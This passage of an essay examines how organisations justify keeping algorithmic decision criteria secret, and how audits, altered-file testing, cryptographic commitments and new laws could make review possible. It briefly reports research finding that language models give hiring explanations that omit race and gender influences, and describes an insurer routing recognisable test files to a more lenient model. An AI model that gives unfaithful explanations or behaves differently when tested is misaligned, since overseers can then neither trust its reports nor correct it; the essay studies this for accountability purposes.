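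An explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes this from an unsound explanation, which cites a factor that had no influence. To prove an omission, a critic has to show that changing the missing factor shifts decisions by more than chance would explain. The hiring and loan studies mostly provide this kind of evidence, but they do not show that the reasons the models gave had no influence. The applicant's debts may have counted against him in both versions, with religion determining whether they were enough to have him rejected.

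No letter can list everything, and some omissions are harmless, but others can ruin otherwise accurate advice. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with missed payments and, separately, anyone with less than a year in their job. An applicant fails on both grounds, but her letter mentions only the missed payments. That reason is true, but if she fixes only that problem, the lender will still refuse her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) finds that in such cases any single reason fails as advice.

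When a decision has several sufficient grounds, a reviewer testing whether the cited reason is false has to change factors in combination as well as one at a time. For this applicant, removing the missed payments alone does not change the decision, and neither does lengthening her employment alone, so a reviewer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If the reviewer lengthens the employment record first and then finds that removing the missed payments changes the outcome, the cited reason was real. In the postcode model, no combination makes missed payments matter, so the explanation is false.

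Proving intent again requires evidence of what people knew, such as a discarded counterfactual or an email about keeping gender out of a letter. A poor match between explanations and decisions is not enough, because an honest bank with an incomplete checklist would produce the same 95 per cent.

It is harder to say what would show that a language model intended to conceal its criteria. Karvonen and Marks found patterns inside several open models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them. This reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 per cent, which is good evidence that information about race and gender affected the decisions, but no evidence that the models were trying to conceal it. They may have produced the sort of justification that people write about job applicants, which seldom mentions race. Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim that the models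 concealed anything deliberately, and point out that the omissions undermine oversight whether or not they were intended.

If an organisation has told a model to leave something out, the instruction is evidence of intent. For example, if an insurer's prompt says "do not mention the predicted length of stay in letters to patients", a court can ask the employee who wrote it what they intended, without having to decide whether a language model can intend anything.

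## Arguments for keeping criteria secret

An insurer may have a defensible reason for leaving predicted lengths of stay out of its letters. It could say that patients would learn to manipulate the prediction, or that a competitor would copy the model. Defenders of opaque systems also argue that the systems make fewer mistakes, that human officials are no easier to understand, and that criteria don't matter if the results are good.

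### People would exploit known criteria

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) explains the first worry. An organisation giving out something scarce can treat everyone alike, by lottery or queue, or choose people by need, skill or risk. It cannot observe these qualities directly, so it estimates them from proxies. Once people know the proxies, some will change what the organisation sees without changing the quality itself. The organisation's decisions then get worse, and in extreme cases become arbitrary. Some groups are also less willing or able to do this, so disclosure could deprive them of places they deserve.

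Secrecy is one of several countermoves they describe. A designer can also collect more data, make the model more complex, change it often, or use factors that people cannot easily alter. They do not defend secrecy outright, because they also value people's freedom to influence how others judge them, and they decline to rank that freedom against accuracy. They also warn, in a passage that Cofone and Strandburg quote, against overstating the inefficiency that gaming causes. They would ask whether gaming could make a set of proxies worse than the other available ways of deciding.

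In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious threat of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The proxy is only loosely tied to what the decision should depend on.
2. The disclosure concerns traits that people can change.
3. Changing them costs less than the better decision is worth.
4. The change improves the result without making the person any more eligible for it.

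The fourth condition excludes much strategic behaviour. Someone who starts paying her debts on time because she learns that lenders check is also becoming a better borrower. A woman who removes signs of her sex from a CV may be correcting an error caused by a program's bias.

A close proxy usually fails the first condition. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, anyone can qualify in a weekend, but hardly anyone without that devotion would volunteer ten hours a week for five years to qualify. They admit some exceptions. For example, police might identify a gang's members very accurately by watching who enters its hideout, but the gang can move as soon as it finds out.

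Learned models seem easier to game in some ways. One program replaces many officials, so a trick that works once works everywhere the program is used, and the program will not detect that every applicant has adopted it. However, a model that combines many inputs may respond only if an applicant changes several of them together, which takes a lot of effort and is hard to plan.

Disclosure can even improve predictions. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) analyses a mathematical model of firms and the people they assess, and finds that transparency benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions. Signalling theory, the branch of game theory that Cofone and Strandburg use, suggests one way this could happen. Suppose an employer secretly favours applicants with a certain certificate. If 30 of 100 capable applicants and 20 of 100 incapable ones have it, the certificate sorts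 110 of the 200 correctly. The employer then announces the criterion. Capable people can pass the course in a week, while the others would need months. If 80 capable and 25 incapable applicants now hold the certificate, it sorts 155 correctly.

### A rehabilitation claim and a tax audit

The length-of-stay model in the invented rehabilitation claim meets the first condition, because days in a facility are a loose proxy for needing care. The other three depend on the input:

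| Input | Could the patient change it? | Cost of changing it | Would she need more care as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | – | – |
| Diagnosis | Hardly, since the hospital records it | High | No, if she faked it |
| Walking before the fall | She could understate it | Low, unless earlier medical notes contradict her | No |
| Living alone | She could claim it falsely | Low, but the insurer can check | No |
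| Living alone | Her husband could move out | High | Probably |

Naming the four inputs would therefore give her two opportunities to lie, both about facts that the insurer can check. Lying would gain her more days in a nursing facility, which would have little appeal if she could manage at home. She cannot change the insurer's choice to predict length of stay. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that organisations should generally disclose their targets, since the people they assess cannot manipulate those targets.

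The nursing facility is better placed to game the model. Its staff record how well patients walk, they deal with the insurer hundreds of times a year, and a facility that charges by the day earns more from longer stays. Staff who saw enough patients' letters could learn which entries lengthen the predicted stay and slant their notes accordingly. The insurer can reduce this risk by comparing the facility's notes with the hospital's, and it can tell a patient what her file says about her household without publishing the model's weights. The risk therefore justifies withholding the full formula from facilities, but it does not justify omitting the prediction from the patient's letter.

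Tax audits make a much better case for secrecy. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, uses a score called DIF to help choose which returns to audit, and keeps the model and each taxpayer's score secret. Suppose the score rises sharply once a shop's claimed expenses pass 40 per cent of its revenue. An owner with revenue of $100,000 and true expenses of $25,000 has been claiming $55,000. If he learns the rule, he can claim $39,000 and keep $14,000 of false deductions with little fear of an audit. All four conditions hold here, because the expense ratio is only a loose proxy for cheating, he reports the figure himself, claiming less costs him only part of his gain, and he is still cheating afterwards.

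Cofone and Strandburg also cite an argument by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt that their conditions do not quite cover. If the IRS announced that it concentrated its audits on restaurants, a dentist would know that he could cheat more safely, without changing his practice or disguising his return. Disclosing a trait that nobody can change may therefore still do harm when a system works by deterrence, which depends on people not knowing whether anyone will check them.

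The IRS audit score only selects whom to examine. If the IRS then demands more tax, it has to justify that under published tax law, and the taxpayer can dispute the demand without seeing the score. In the rehabilitation claim, the secret prediction ends the payments. Secrecy is easier to defend when the criteria only select whom to investigate than when they determine whether someone loses a benefit. The audit score still needs oversight, because nobody outside the IRS can tell whether it sends auditors disproportionately to one group. An oversight body could examine the score without revealing it to taxpayers.

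Cofone and Strandburg accept that keeping a gameable proxy secret is sometimes the best society can do, because a better proxy would be too difficult or expensive to build. But an organisation should first consider improving the proxy. They describe a software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. The company could hide this criterion, or it could switch to grades in software engineering, announce the change, and perhaps get better-qualified applicants.

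### Competitors would copy the system

The trade secrecy argument is that a competitor who can copy a disclosed decision system can charge less for it, because the competitor has no development costs to recover. Developers who expect this will invest less, and the quality of decisions will suffer. Trade secret law also exists to punish theft, but that purpose is irrelevant when a government orders disclosure, since nobody has stolen anything.

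This reasoning fails if a public body paid for the work. New York City's crime laboratory developed its own DNA software, so taxpayers had already covered the cost and the laboratory did not need protection from competition to recover it. Cofone and Strandburg see no justification for trade secrecy in wholly non-commercial settings. They extend the point to software that a company builds to order for an agency, because the company can include its development costs in the price. They make an exception for a product that a company develops at its own risk and sells to many agencies, because the company may have a real investment to protect.

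Much of the software that American police and courts use seems to fall within this exception. Ram describes how CMI, which makes a common breath-testing device, has repeatedly fought orders to disclose its source code in criminal cases. Harris Corporation, which makes devices that track mobile phones, got the federal government's help in hiding even the devices' existence from defence lawyers and courts, partly on trade secret grounds.

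Ram replies that secrecy is only one way to reward invention. The government is the main buyer of these tools and often funds research, so it could pay developers through grants, prizes or tax incentives and require disclosure in return. She also argues that courts need not wait for such schemes before ordering disclosure. This is riskier, because a company that invested expecting secrecy could lose money before other rewards were in place.

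The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in favor of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the program as a trade secret. Ram reports that the court approved its use in sentencing although nobody had disclosed the source code, and found no violation of due process. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The federal government had recommended declining it but conceded that some uses of an undisclosed risk-assessment algorithm might raise constitutional concerns.

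A defendant awaiting sentence does not compete with Northpointe, and a court could let his expert examine the company's program under an order that forbids sharing it. New Jersey's appeals court took that approach to TrueAllele, the DNA program in Corey Pickett's murder case. Such an order largely preserves the developer's advantage over its rivals, so a court that denies all access on trade secret grounds needs to explain why a protective order would not be enough.

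The argument changes when an insurer builds a tool for its own use. If the rehabilitation insurer spends $5 million on its length-of-stay model and saves $20 million a year by planning discharges better, it recovers its investment in three months whether or not anyone copies the model. Its economists could answer that if every rival had the model, competition would force all the insurers to pass the savings on in lower premiums, and only the inventor would have paid the $5 million. That is a fair objection to publishing the whole model, but it gives the insurer no reason to refuse a patient her own prediction or a regulator confidential access.

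Secrecy can also reward the wrong kind of invention. Buyers normally encourage good products by paying more for them, but patients cannot easily judge the quality of a decision system, even after it has decided their claims. If an insurer's model saves $20 million by ending necessary care early, protecting it encourages other insurers to build similar models. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* summarises the law professor Jennifer Oliva's argument that trade secret claims effectively exempt these programs from outside validation. She notes that before hospitals can buy software to diagnose and treat patients, the Food and Drug Administration must test it, but software that decides whether insurance will pay usually faces no such check.

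When the consumer group Consumers Union sought the scoring models of the insurers AIG, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and State Farm, the companies successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public interest, according to Cofone and Strandburg.

### Opaque models make fewer mistakes

The most accurate model may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and every wrong decision harms someone. If a disclosure rule forces an insurer to use a simpler model, more patients may lose care they need. Cofone and Strandburg quote the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that people should not give up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods. He points out that in medicine, a transparent model might win doctors' trust now but lead to worse care later.

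In the best-known reply, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the inputs are already meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of past arrests, a model simple enough to read can usually predict about as well as an opaque one. Most of the systems discussed here use tables of such facts. Her argument is weaker for images or free text, where a single pixel or word means little. Cofone and Strandburg, who broadly agree with her, cite a 2022 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues of models for public policy, as well as research on fraud detection that examines the trade-off between readability and accuracy. An organisation that claims to need an opaque model should therefore have to build a good readable one and show, by testing both on its own data, that the opaque model predicts better.

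Even if an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one, it may leave more mistakes uncorrected, because people may be able to correct more of the readable model's mistakes. Suppose the opaque model gets 92 per cent of 10,000 claims right and the readable one gets 90 per cent right, so they make 800 and 1,000 mistakes. If patients and doctors can correct a tenth of the opaque model's mistakes but three-tenths of the readable one's, 720 and 700 remain, and the readable model does slightly better. If the readable model had got only 87 per cent right, 910 of its mistakes would remain and the opaque model would be the better choice. Three-tenths may be optimistic, since corrections depend on people using what they learn, and patients in private Medicare plans appeal only a small share of denials.

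These calculations assume that accuracy means making the right decision. Developers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean how often a model correctly predicts its target on data like its training data. For the rehabilitation insurer, that target is length of stay, not need.

The accuracy argument also defends only complexity, not secrecy, since an insurer can disclose the target and inputs of even the most complex model.

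### Human decision-makers are opaque too

Bambauer and Zarsky say that people, like automated systems, follow rules based on proxies when they choose between others, and that some of these rules are instinctive and hidden even from the people who follow them. A doctor who refuses a claim, for example, may not know that she did so because she was tired or because the patient reminded her of someone. If society accepts such decisions from doctors and judges, it seems inconsistent to reject them from software. John Zerilli and colleagues raised this question of a double standard in 2019.

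Critics cannot demand a complete account of how a system reached its answer, since no official could give one either. But officials can still owe reasons, and *Goldberg* already requires American welfare officials to give them and identify their evidence. A patient who asks for the facts and the rule behind her refusal is holding the insurer's software to a similar standard.

There is also a case for holding software to a higher standard than doctors. Doctors differ in their prejudices, so a patient treated unfairly by one may do better with another. An unmodified scoring model returns the same answer for the same file each time, and if every claim goes through the same program, one bad criterion affects them all.

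That consistency also makes a model easier to test. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, because an examiner can change one fact in a case and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. If a doctor is asked whether she would have approved a man with the same injury, she can only guess, and she has an interest in the answer.

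This is a good argument for using software, but it presupposes a great deal of access. The examiner needs:

- the version of the model that made the decision
- the patient's file as the system received it
- permission to run altered files, as many times as necessary
- the threshold and any instructions about what to do with the score
- the training data and the records of how the developers chose the target, if the question is why the model treats a fact as it does
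- other people's cases and results, if the question is whether a group fares worse

An organisation that withholds its software's data and code cannot defend the software as easier to examine than a person. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case, for example, cannot rerun nH Predict without its data and code, but they can seek testimony from doctors, whose memories may be poor.

### Good results are enough

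One could reply that patients care about getting the right decision, not about how the insurer reaches it. If independent checks show that a system rarely refuses people who qualify or approves people who don't, and works equally well for every group, its criteria may seem unimportant. Cofone and Strandburg partly agree, saying that accountability provides no major reason to disclose the details of a proxy that makes few mistakes of either kind in every group. They would still usually favour disclosure where no commercial interest is at stake, since it would do little harm.

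A law may forbid a criterion precisely because it predicts well. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of the Affordable Care Act, which stops American health insurers from considering existing illnesses when they set the terms and price of a plan. Existing illnesses are very relevant to future costs, but Congress chose to spread those costs across everyone. An insurer that secretly used medical histories would predict costs more accurately than its law-abiding competitors, so a regulator who looked only at prediction errors would rate it highest.

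Comparing error rates between groups may also fail to reveal an unlawful criterion. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group would do the job well. Its program sets the pass mark at 60 for men and 65 for women because those marks best fit the employer's past records. In each group, the program rejects 25 people who would do well and passes 25 who would not. A single pass mark would have produced 130 mistakes instead of 100. The results look accurate and even-handed, but the program rejects a woman who scores 63 and passes a man with the same score. American employment law prohibits relying on sex in this way.

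Cofone and Strandburg say it is reasonable to consider a proxy unbiased if its pattern of errors is the same for two groups. This example is an exception, since the errors match only because the program treats the groups differently. An examiner could discover that by reading the rule or by changing "female" to "male" in one file. The woman has a complaint even if she would have done the job badly, because the employer may not use her sex to decide.

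Error rates can also be much less certain than they look. A parole board learns whether the people it released were arrested again, but it never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done. A lender sees which of its customers default, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The unseen mistakes are wrongful refusals, which the people affected most want to challenge. An error rate is also misleading if the program predicts the wrong outcome, such as arrests when the board cares about violent crime, and outsiders can discover this only if they know what the program predicts.

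Good results justify requiring less disclosure in some cases. If a program sets the order in which routine claims are paid, and independent tests show that it rarely makes mistakes, a patient loses little by not knowing how it works. But when a refusal could leave her without necessary care, she cannot tell from a low average error rate whether her own case is one of the mistakes.

### Those who choose secrecy benefit from it

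All of these arguments depend on facts that the organisation knows better than anyone else, such as how easily people could game its system or how much it spent on development. Cofone and Strandburg therefore ask whether outsiders should believe the organisation's claims about them. They treat this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has interests of its own. For example, a homeowner has this problem with a builder if she cannot see the work behind the plaster.

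The first premise is that organisations making important decisions about people act as agents of the public, and the second is that their interests differ from the public's. A wrongful refusal deprives the patient of care but may save the insurer money. Disclosure benefits patients and the public, while the insurer bears the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment. Public bodies have similar conflicts. An elected judge may fear the headlines if a released defendant reoffends, but few people notice an unnecessary detention.

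The third premise is that outsiders see the decisions but not the effort and compromises behind them, so they cannot tell a difficult problem from careless work. The fourth is that gaming and trade secrecy make convenient excuses. An organisation with a poor or biased system is unlikely to admit that it wants to keep it that way, so it would use the same arguments as one with a real secret to protect. Someone outside the organisation should therefore check its reasons for secrecy before accepting them, though some will turn out to be true.

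The first premise is easy to accept for a welfare office, which exercises powers that the public gave it, but much more contentious for a private company. Cofone and Strandburg argue that antidiscrimination laws and consumer protection rules make employers, landlords and lenders the public's agents for certain purposes. A bank could answer that it acts for its shareholders and merely has to obey the law, as a driver obeys speed limits without becoming an agent of the state. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that the proper scope of such duties is disputed and do not try to settle it.

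The premise is more plausible for a Medicare Advantage insurer than for a travel insurer, which has no public role. A Medicare Advantage insurer contracts with a federal agency to provide a public benefit, so it is natural to say that it acts for the public when it decides whether a patient qualifies.

Most of the conclusion holds without this premise. Courts do not normally take an interested party's word for facts that only it knows, whether or not it is anyone's agent. A patient with a contract and a bank customer with a legal right to reasons can ask for evidence that secrecy is necessary. The premise matters more where no contract or law requires disclosure. If a bank refuses a business loan for a lawful but eccentric reason, the public can demand to know that reason only if the bank owes the public more than obeying existing law.

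The argument also applies to whoever does the checking. Cofone and Strandburg assume for their purposes that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, but they acknowledge that this is a complex problem in itself. A regulator may neglect work that nobody sees or avoid a fight with a powerful industry. If the regulator examines secrecy claims in private, the public has to trust another agent whose effort it cannot observe.

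The checks can be fairly simple. If an insurer says that patients would game its model, a regulator can ask which input they would change, what changing it would take and how the insurer verifies that input now. If the insurer says that rivals would copy the model, the regulator can ask how much the insurer spent on it, whether it has already recovered the money and why a confidential inspection would help a competitor. An insurer with a genuine concern should be able to answer these questions.

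## Rules, audits and model choices that make review possible

A regulator who wants to question an insurer's secrecy about an automated decision system needs a sign that the system deserves closer review. The system's error profile, which counts its mistakes by type, can provide one.

### What a lopsided error count justifies asking

Suppose independent doctors check 1,000 claims and find that 700 were valid and 300 were not. Two systems have decided the same claims, and each made 60 mistakes:

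| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly refused | 30 of 700 (4.3%) | 57 of 700 (8.1%) |
| Invalid claims wrongly paid | 30 of 300 (10%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Refusals that were wrong | 30 of 300 (10%) | 57 of 354 (16%) |

Both systems are 94 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. But B refuses valid claims nearly twice as often as A. It also refuses 54 more claims in total, half of them valid. At $10,000 a claim, an insurer that chose B over A would keep an extra $540,000, including $270,000 it owed patients.

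Given a profile like B's, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the insurer should disclose more unless it can justify the imbalance. A regulator could ask who chose the threshold, whether anyone had tested a lower one, and how much the insurer expected to save. The insurer may have a good answer, since some imbalances are proper. Criminal courts are supposed to let many guilty people go rather than convict an innocent one. For food stamps, Cofone and Strandburg think that refusing a family in need is almost certainly worse than paying one that does not qualify. The insurer would have to explain why rehabilitation calls for the opposite preference. It might argue that patients can appeal a refusal, but it seldom recovers money it has paid out.

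The imbalance does not prove that anyone intended it, since the 57 refusals might come from a fault that drops the last pages of long files. The imbalance also does not show which criterion was actually used, or whether a particular patient is among the 57. System A also needs scrutiny, because although its two counts are equal, it gets invalid claims wrong more than twice as often as valid ones.

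An error profile should also show how mistakes fall on different groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall but is 97 per cent accurate for one group and 65 per cent accurate for another. This can happen if the second group makes up about a fifth of the population. Even when a system is equally accurate for two groups, it can make different kinds of mistakes about them. The COMPAS program had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often counted against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

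Calculating any of this requires knowing which claims were valid, and companies may say they don't know. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a company unable to estimate its error profile has failed a minimum standard for using the system, and that a regulator might ban the system until the company produces an estimate. This is a fair demand on an insurer, which can pay independent doctors to re-examine a sample of files. It is harder for a lender to meet, because its wrongful refusals stay unseen. For such cases, Cofone and Strandburg would fall back on the distribution of outcomes across groups, which anyone with the records can calculate.

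The sample also has to be large enough to compare the two systems. Among 100 claims, a reviewer would expect three wrongful refusals from System A and about six from System B, and chance could easily make System A look worse.

### Different access for different reviewers

Once an error profile raises a question, somebody has to see more of the system to answer it. Cofone and Strandburg consider disclosure to the public the best kind, but the public includes competitors and people who might game the system. They therefore suggest giving the most sensitive material to intermediaries such as courts, expert agencies and independent auditors. For the invented rehabilitation claim, the division might look like this:

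| Reviewer | Material | What it makes possible | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | The prediction, her data, the result with corrected entries, the appeal deadline | Correcting her file and appealing in time | Comparing her treatment with other patients' |
| A court's expert, under a protective order | The exact model, her file as the system received it, staff instructions, change logs, permission to run altered files | Finding what decided her claim | Telling the public what he found |
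| A regulator | Error profile, results by group, a sample of files, records of how the insurer chose the target and threshold | Judging the practice and ordering a change | Reopening one claim before the patient's money runs out |
| The public | The target, types of input, sources of data, error profile | Arguing about whether the criterion is proper | Verifying the insurer's account |

Disclosure can also happen in phases. Cofone and Strandburg would start with facts that nobody can exploit, such as the sources of the data and what the system is meant to predict, and require more detail if those facts suggest a problem. A company with a sound system would then not have to hand over everything, but the company prepares the early material itself. Cofone and Strandburg warn that a high-level description has limited use, since an employer can describe its hiring program as fair without showing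 whether the training data favoured one group.

Redacted code, another of their options, has a similar weakness because the company decides which lines are too sensitive to show. New York's crime laboratory could have blacked out the function that dropped loci at 97 per cent and still shown a defence expert how the rest of its DNA program worked.

Intermediaries have their own interests. An auditor who depends on the insurer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, so Cofone and Strandburg want to consider who pays the auditor. They also suggest that unions or public interest groups could examine systems on behalf of the people affected, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to them. Reviewers may need to understand both machine learning and rehabilitation medicine, and few people do. Court access also has the drawback of helping only those who can afford to sue.

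### Testing with altered files

A reviewer who is allowed to run altered files through a system can look directly for the criterion it uses. Many audit laws do not guarantee this access. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that what it means to "audit" an AI system is often vague. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules under New York City's hiring law do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

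Suppose a regulator wants to know whether having a spouse at home makes an insurer's language model more likely to refuse a patient payment. She takes 1,000 real files and runs each one twice unchanged. In 40 cases the two answers differ, because the model's output varies by chance. She then changes only the household entry, and 100 decisions change, about 60 more than chance would produce. If nearly all of the extra changes are from payment to refusal when the file lists a spouse, she has good evidence that the entry matters.

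The insurer must not be able to recognise the test. If the altered files arrive in one batch from the regulator's address, the insurer could route them to a more generous version of the model. The regulator can avoid this by testing a sealed copy of the version in daily use. But that test would leave out the doctor who signs the refusals, so it would not show whether the doctor corrects the model's mistakes. To test the whole process, the regulator would have to slip invented claims into the insurer's ordinary queue, which requires legal authority and believable medical records.

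Altered files can be unrealistic. If the regulator changes a patient's age from 79 to 30 but leaves in a record of thirty years of retirement, it learns little about how the model treats real 30-year-olds. The insurer also reasonably worries that someone who runs enough queries can build a close copy of the model. Capping the number of queries and banning the sharing of answers would address that without blocking the test.

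If the regulator shows that having a spouse at home reduces a patient's cover by five days, the insurer might reply that spouses do provide care. The regulator would then need evidence about what happens to these patients after they go home.

### Proof that the insurer used the model it disclosed

The regulator's sealed copy is useful only if it is the same model that decided real claims. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to check for this kind of match without making the model public.

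The basic tool is a commitment. Before the insurer starts using a model, it combines the model's weights, w, with a long random number, r, and puts both through a hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short string:

c = H(w, r)

The insurer runs its model file and a random number through a hash function, H, and publishes the resulting string, c. Nobody can recover the model's weights from c, and the insurer cannot in practice find different weights that produce the same string. If a court later orders the insurer to hand over the model, an expert can run the file and the random number through H and check that the result matches c. If the insurer has swapped or retrained the model, the strings will differ.

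A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting the patient check her own decision. The insurer also commits to her file, x, and sends her the output, y. It attaches a proof that it holds a w and an x matching the two commitments, and that the model returns y when given x. Her lawyer can verify the proof with ordinary software. If every patient's proof refers to the same published c, the patients know that the insurer applied the same model to all of them.

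Such a guarantee would prevent some abuses that are otherwise very hard to detect, such as using a special version of the model for expensive patients. But the proof would still be valid if x wrongly recorded a dead husband as living at home, or if the model had been trained on the wrong target. It also cannot show whether the claim was decided by the prediction or by a doctor who read the nurses' notes. The proof therefore protects a review against a substitute model, but it does not give reviewers the criterion or the facts, or assess either.

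A computer can produce a commitment in seconds, but a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than running the model once. An insurer could easily afford that for a scorecard, but it might be a serious expense for a large language model. Developers also usually have to convert the model's numbers to a form that the proof system can handle, and the rounding can change a score that falls very close to the threshold. For most insurers, a published commitment and a sealed copy held by the regulator would probably provide much of the benefit of a proof at a small fraction of the cost.

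### Models short enough to read

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if the patient could read the model. Suppose the insurer replaces its length-of-stay model with a short list of rules. Staff start at the top and stop at the first rule that fits:

1. If the patient cannot get out of bed without help, continue payment.
2. If she lives alone and cannot climb stairs, continue payment.
3. If illness made her miss three or more days of therapy, send the file to a doctor.
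4. In all other cases, end payment.

The patient can get out of bed but cannot climb stairs, and her file wrongly says that her husband lives with her. She missed no therapy, so rule 4 ends payment. If she has the list and her file, she can see within a minute that rule 2 should have applied. She can also challenge the rule itself, because a patient whose husband is 85 and uses a wheelchair gets no help on the stairs but counts under rule 2 as having it.

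A list like this lets a layperson find the criterion, check it against the facts and argue about whether it is proper before an appeal deadline. But the list cannot force anyone to change the decision, and it looks so clear that its weaknesses are easy to miss.

The difficult judgement may move into the inputs. A therapist who watched a patient struggle up four steps with a rail could honestly record either that she "cannot climb stairs" or that she can. If the insurer tells its staff to count four steps as success, the criterion that decides the case is in that instruction, not in the list.

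A list that a program learned from past stays can preserve an old payment practice just as an opaque model can. Several lists may also fit the records equally well. If one uses stairs and another uses walking distance, they will refuse different patients even if both are right 90 per cent of the time. The insurer can then pick the cheaper list.

Lists also become harder to read as they grow. The thirtieth rule applies only to people to whom none of the first 29 applied, so a reader has to keep all of them in mind to know whom it affects. A four-line list leaves out most of what nurses write. Rule 3 sensibly sends unusual cases to a doctor, but this helps only if she reads the file.

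### When the law requires an explanation

No current law requires insurers to choose a readable model, but several give people rights to explanations or records. How much these laws help depends largely on which decisions they cover.

Article 86 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it can still apply when a human signs off on the decision. In this respect it is broader than the data protection right that CK used against Dun & Bradstreet, which covers only automated decisions.

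The right may still not cover the rehabilitation claim. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it does not mention claims handling. A private insurer could therefore have to explain a customer's premium to her but not, under Article 86, its refusal to pay her claim. The list does cover systems that public authorities, or those acting for them, use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, including healthcare. In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for the listed systems to December 2027. People probably can't make much use of Article 86 before then, because the right applies only when a system counts as high-risk.

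Colorado replaced its AI law before the old one took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It eliminates the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements concern individual decisions. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, an aggregator's summary, lists advance notice, records kept for three years, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review.

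On paper, that combination restores more of a review than most laws do. The patient could find out about the prediction, correct the entry about her husband and get a person to reconsider. The three-year record would also help a court, if it includes the version of the model that made the decision. But dropping the duty to prevent discrimination weakens review of whether a criterion is permissible. Someone who learns exactly why the decision went against her would have to find another law that forbids that reason.

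The Colorado law applies when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) defines an adverse outcome to include a decision that materially reduces someone's access to a service. The insurer's decision to stop paying for rehabilitation seems to fit that wording, if it falls in one of the fields the law covers. It is much less clear whether the law would apply to a prediction that only set the date of a doctor's review, which is how UnitedHealth describes its practice.

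The start date of 1 January 2027 is not certain. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that the state's attorney general must first write rules on what companies have to disclose, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions a lawsuit by the AI company xAI that could cause a delay. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) also describes a non-binding framework in which the White House asks Congress to override "unduly burdensome" state AI laws while leaving states their power to protect consumers.

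California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, and the main duties begin in January 2027. Businesses must give notice, offer an opt-out in some cases, and explain on request how a system reached its output and how the business used it. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A doctor who clicks "deny" on forty files at once would not meet that definition, so her signature would not exempt the business. The rules may still not cover health insurers, because the covered decisions include healthcare services but do not name insurance, and California's privacy law exempts much of the medical information that federal law already protects.

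American insurers answer mainly to state insurance departments. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the heads of those departments, adopted a model bulletin on AI. It states that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and that insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems and show it to examiners. The commissioners have also been developing an evaluation tool, a standard set of questions for examiners to ask insurers. Both are meant for regulators, who could use them to find out that an insurer never tested its model, but the patient would not be notified as a result or have her claim reopened.

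Mello and colleagues report from a 2024 NAIC survey of large health insurers that 37 per cent used AI for prior authorization and 44 per cent for deciding claims, but fewer than a quarter told healthcare providers when they had used it. Many did not document how accurate their models were or test them for bias. One large insurer had about 1,000 AI tools, which the researchers consider too many for meaningful oversight. They want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what the results were.

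### What New York City's audit law produced

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get the group's impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal agencies have used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

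For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report found that over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software doesn't score applicants, so the gap between the two percentages overstates how many employers ignored the law.

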